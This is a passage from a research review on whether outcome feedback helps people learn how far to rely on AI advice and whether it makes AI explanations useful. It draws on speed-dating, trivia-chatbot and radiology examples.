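None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen tasks that are easier to learn, or tasks on which people were better than the AI, which is associated with synergy regardless of feedback. Berger and colleagues tested such explanations by adding the characteristics from the original analysis to their model alongside feedback. The estimates had the same direction in all 12 versions of the model, which makes it less likely that any one of those characteristics explains the link. A combination of them, or something nobody recorded, still could. Berger and colleagues accept that the link may not be causal and call for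 experiments that vary feedback.

They also point out that their method could underestimate the benefit, because most papers report average performance across a whole session, including the early cases in which people have had little chance to learn. In three studies with data on individual cases, people learned over time to follow a better AI if they had informative signals about it, but not otherwise.

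### Experiments that vary feedback

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, had already run two experiments of the kind Berger and colleagues call for. Their 1,511 participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They first did this alone, then went through the same couples again with an AI's estimates and could revise their own. The AI was correct about 79% of the time in tests on new data and was more accurate on average than the participants.

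The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six conditions. In equal numbers of conditions, people saw no explanation, a bar chart of what influenced the AI in general, or a bar chart of what influenced it for the couple in question. In half of the conditions, people also learned after each revised estimate whether the couple had wanted a second date. The researchers could therefore test the separate effects of explanations and feedback, and whether the two work better together.

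Feedback made people move further towards the AI's estimate, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It improved accuracy less, reducing errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, and only the first reduction was significant. Explanations did not detectably improve accuracy in either experiment, and adding feedback did not make them more useful.

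This is the most direct evidence against the idea that explanations start to work once people get feedback, but it covers only one kind of explanation and one task. Only ten couples counted towards the results, so at the AI's usual error rate, people would have seen about two wrong predictions, far too few to learn what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong. A bar chart may also look much the same whether the AI is right or wrong. The effects are also hard to compare with Berger and colleagues' 0.60, because Ahn and colleagues measured them against the spread of single estimates, which is wider than the spread of people's average scores.

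Ahn and colleagues looked into why people followed the AI more without becoming much more accurate. Some had started to revise past the AI's estimate. If a person first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and changes to 80%, the weight of advice is (40 − 80) / (40 − 60) = 2, because they moved twice the distance to the AI's estimate. Feedback raised the share of such overshooting from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share of revisions that moved away from the AI's estimate from 3.2% to 6.6%. When following the AI had made their estimate worse, people with feedback followed it less on the next case.

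That reaction is understandable but often mistaken. If an AI gives a second date a 70% chance, and its estimates are accurate, three in ten such couples will not want one. A single disappointment is therefore weak evidence about whether to trust the next estimate. People learn more easily from feedback when the correct answer depends less on luck.

The overshooting may also have been more reasonable than it seems. The researchers measured accuracy by the distance between a person's estimate and the outcome, which counted as either 100% or 0%. On that measure, someone who believes a date is 70% likely does best on average by saying 100%. Participants earned their bonus under a different rule that rewards honest probabilities, but feedback that showed only 100% or 0% could still have encouraged extreme answers.

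Feedback had a much larger effect in a more recent set of experiments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability on their own, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth conversation tested how this record had affected people's trust.

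| How often people trusted the chatbot | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not learn to prefer the reliable chatbot. They chose their own answers first and could discuss the question for up to five minutes, but they still did not discover that the other chatbot was wrong every time. People cannot use an answer to judge a chatbot if they cannot tell whether the answer is right, and these questions were difficult. Students in an earlier test got only 47% right, slightly less than guessing would achieve.

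Feedback lowered trust in Jones and colleagues' unreliable chatbot and raised trust in Ahn and colleagues' fairly accurate AI. In both cases it moved people towards the level of reliance that the AI's accuracy justified. But a chatbot's reliability is easiest to learn when it is always right or always wrong. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, where all 123 participants received feedback, people did not trust a chatbot that was right half the time significantly more than one that was always wrong.

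Learning how reliable an AI is overall is also different from learning which of its answers to reject. Jones and colleagues found limited evidence that people could tell which to reject. Chatbots arguing for the truth were more persuasive than those arguing against it only when the person was already very confident in their own answer. If an AI is right 80% of the time, its good record will lead people to follow the wrong 20% of its answers too, unless something about the case makes them suspicious.

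Their third experiment comes close to testing explanations together with feedback. Some participants talked to the chatbot, while others saw only a line naming its recommended answer. The researchers varied feedback in both groups. Conversations were considerably more persuasive than the bare line, but a good record did not increase trust significantly more in conversations than with the bare line. People could apparently learn from the outcomes alone which source to trust, and the chatbot's arguments did not help them learn this better.

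Other experiments confirm that feedback is not enough to make an explanation useful. Marusich and colleagues showed everyone the right answer after each of 20 predictions, and GPT-4o's explanations still did not detectably improve accuracy. The claim that explanations need feedback may be true for explanations that look different when the AI is wrong, provided that people see enough errors to notice the difference. To test this, researchers would have to run longer experiments with such explanations, vary feedback at random and measure error recovery in the later cases.

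### When feedback comes late or not at all

Many people who use AI at work rarely find out soon enough whether a decision was right. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) therefore gave participants no feedback, to reproduce professional settings where feedback is absent or comes much later and people have to form their opinion of an AI from the experience of using it.

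*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found no overall sign of learning when people used an AI repeatedly without feedback. Participants judged from pictures whether someone was over or under 21, with recommendations from the AI. The paper suggests testing several kinds of feedback separately, since knowing the right answer, the AI's accuracy and one's own accuracy could each change behaviour differently.

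Feedback at work can also be one-sided. A radiologist who recalls a woman after a mammogram can learn fairly soon whether she has cancer. If the radiologist clears her and misses a cancer, it may not be found for a year or more, and another doctor may find it. Radiologists would then learn much faster about an AI's false alarms than about the cancers it fails to mark. They might come to give its marks too little weight and be too ready to clear a woman when it marks nothing.

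Organisations can avoid the delay by letting people practise on old cases with known outcomes. Müller describes two studies in which people learned to tell similar categories apart from feedback that included heatmaps. People trained this way did better in a later test. Shymanski and colleagues' retirement-benefit experiment also combined practice, correct answers and explanations. People who received useful explanations made smaller errors afterwards than those who received empty ones.

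In these studies, people learned to do the task themselves. That should make them better at recognising wrong advice, but the researchers did not test this. For practice to teach people when to overrule an AI, the old cases would also have to include enough of the errors it makes in actual use. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time makes only five errors in 100 ordinary cases, so trainers would need to add more. They would also need to tell people about the added errors, so that people don't think the AI is less reliable than it is.
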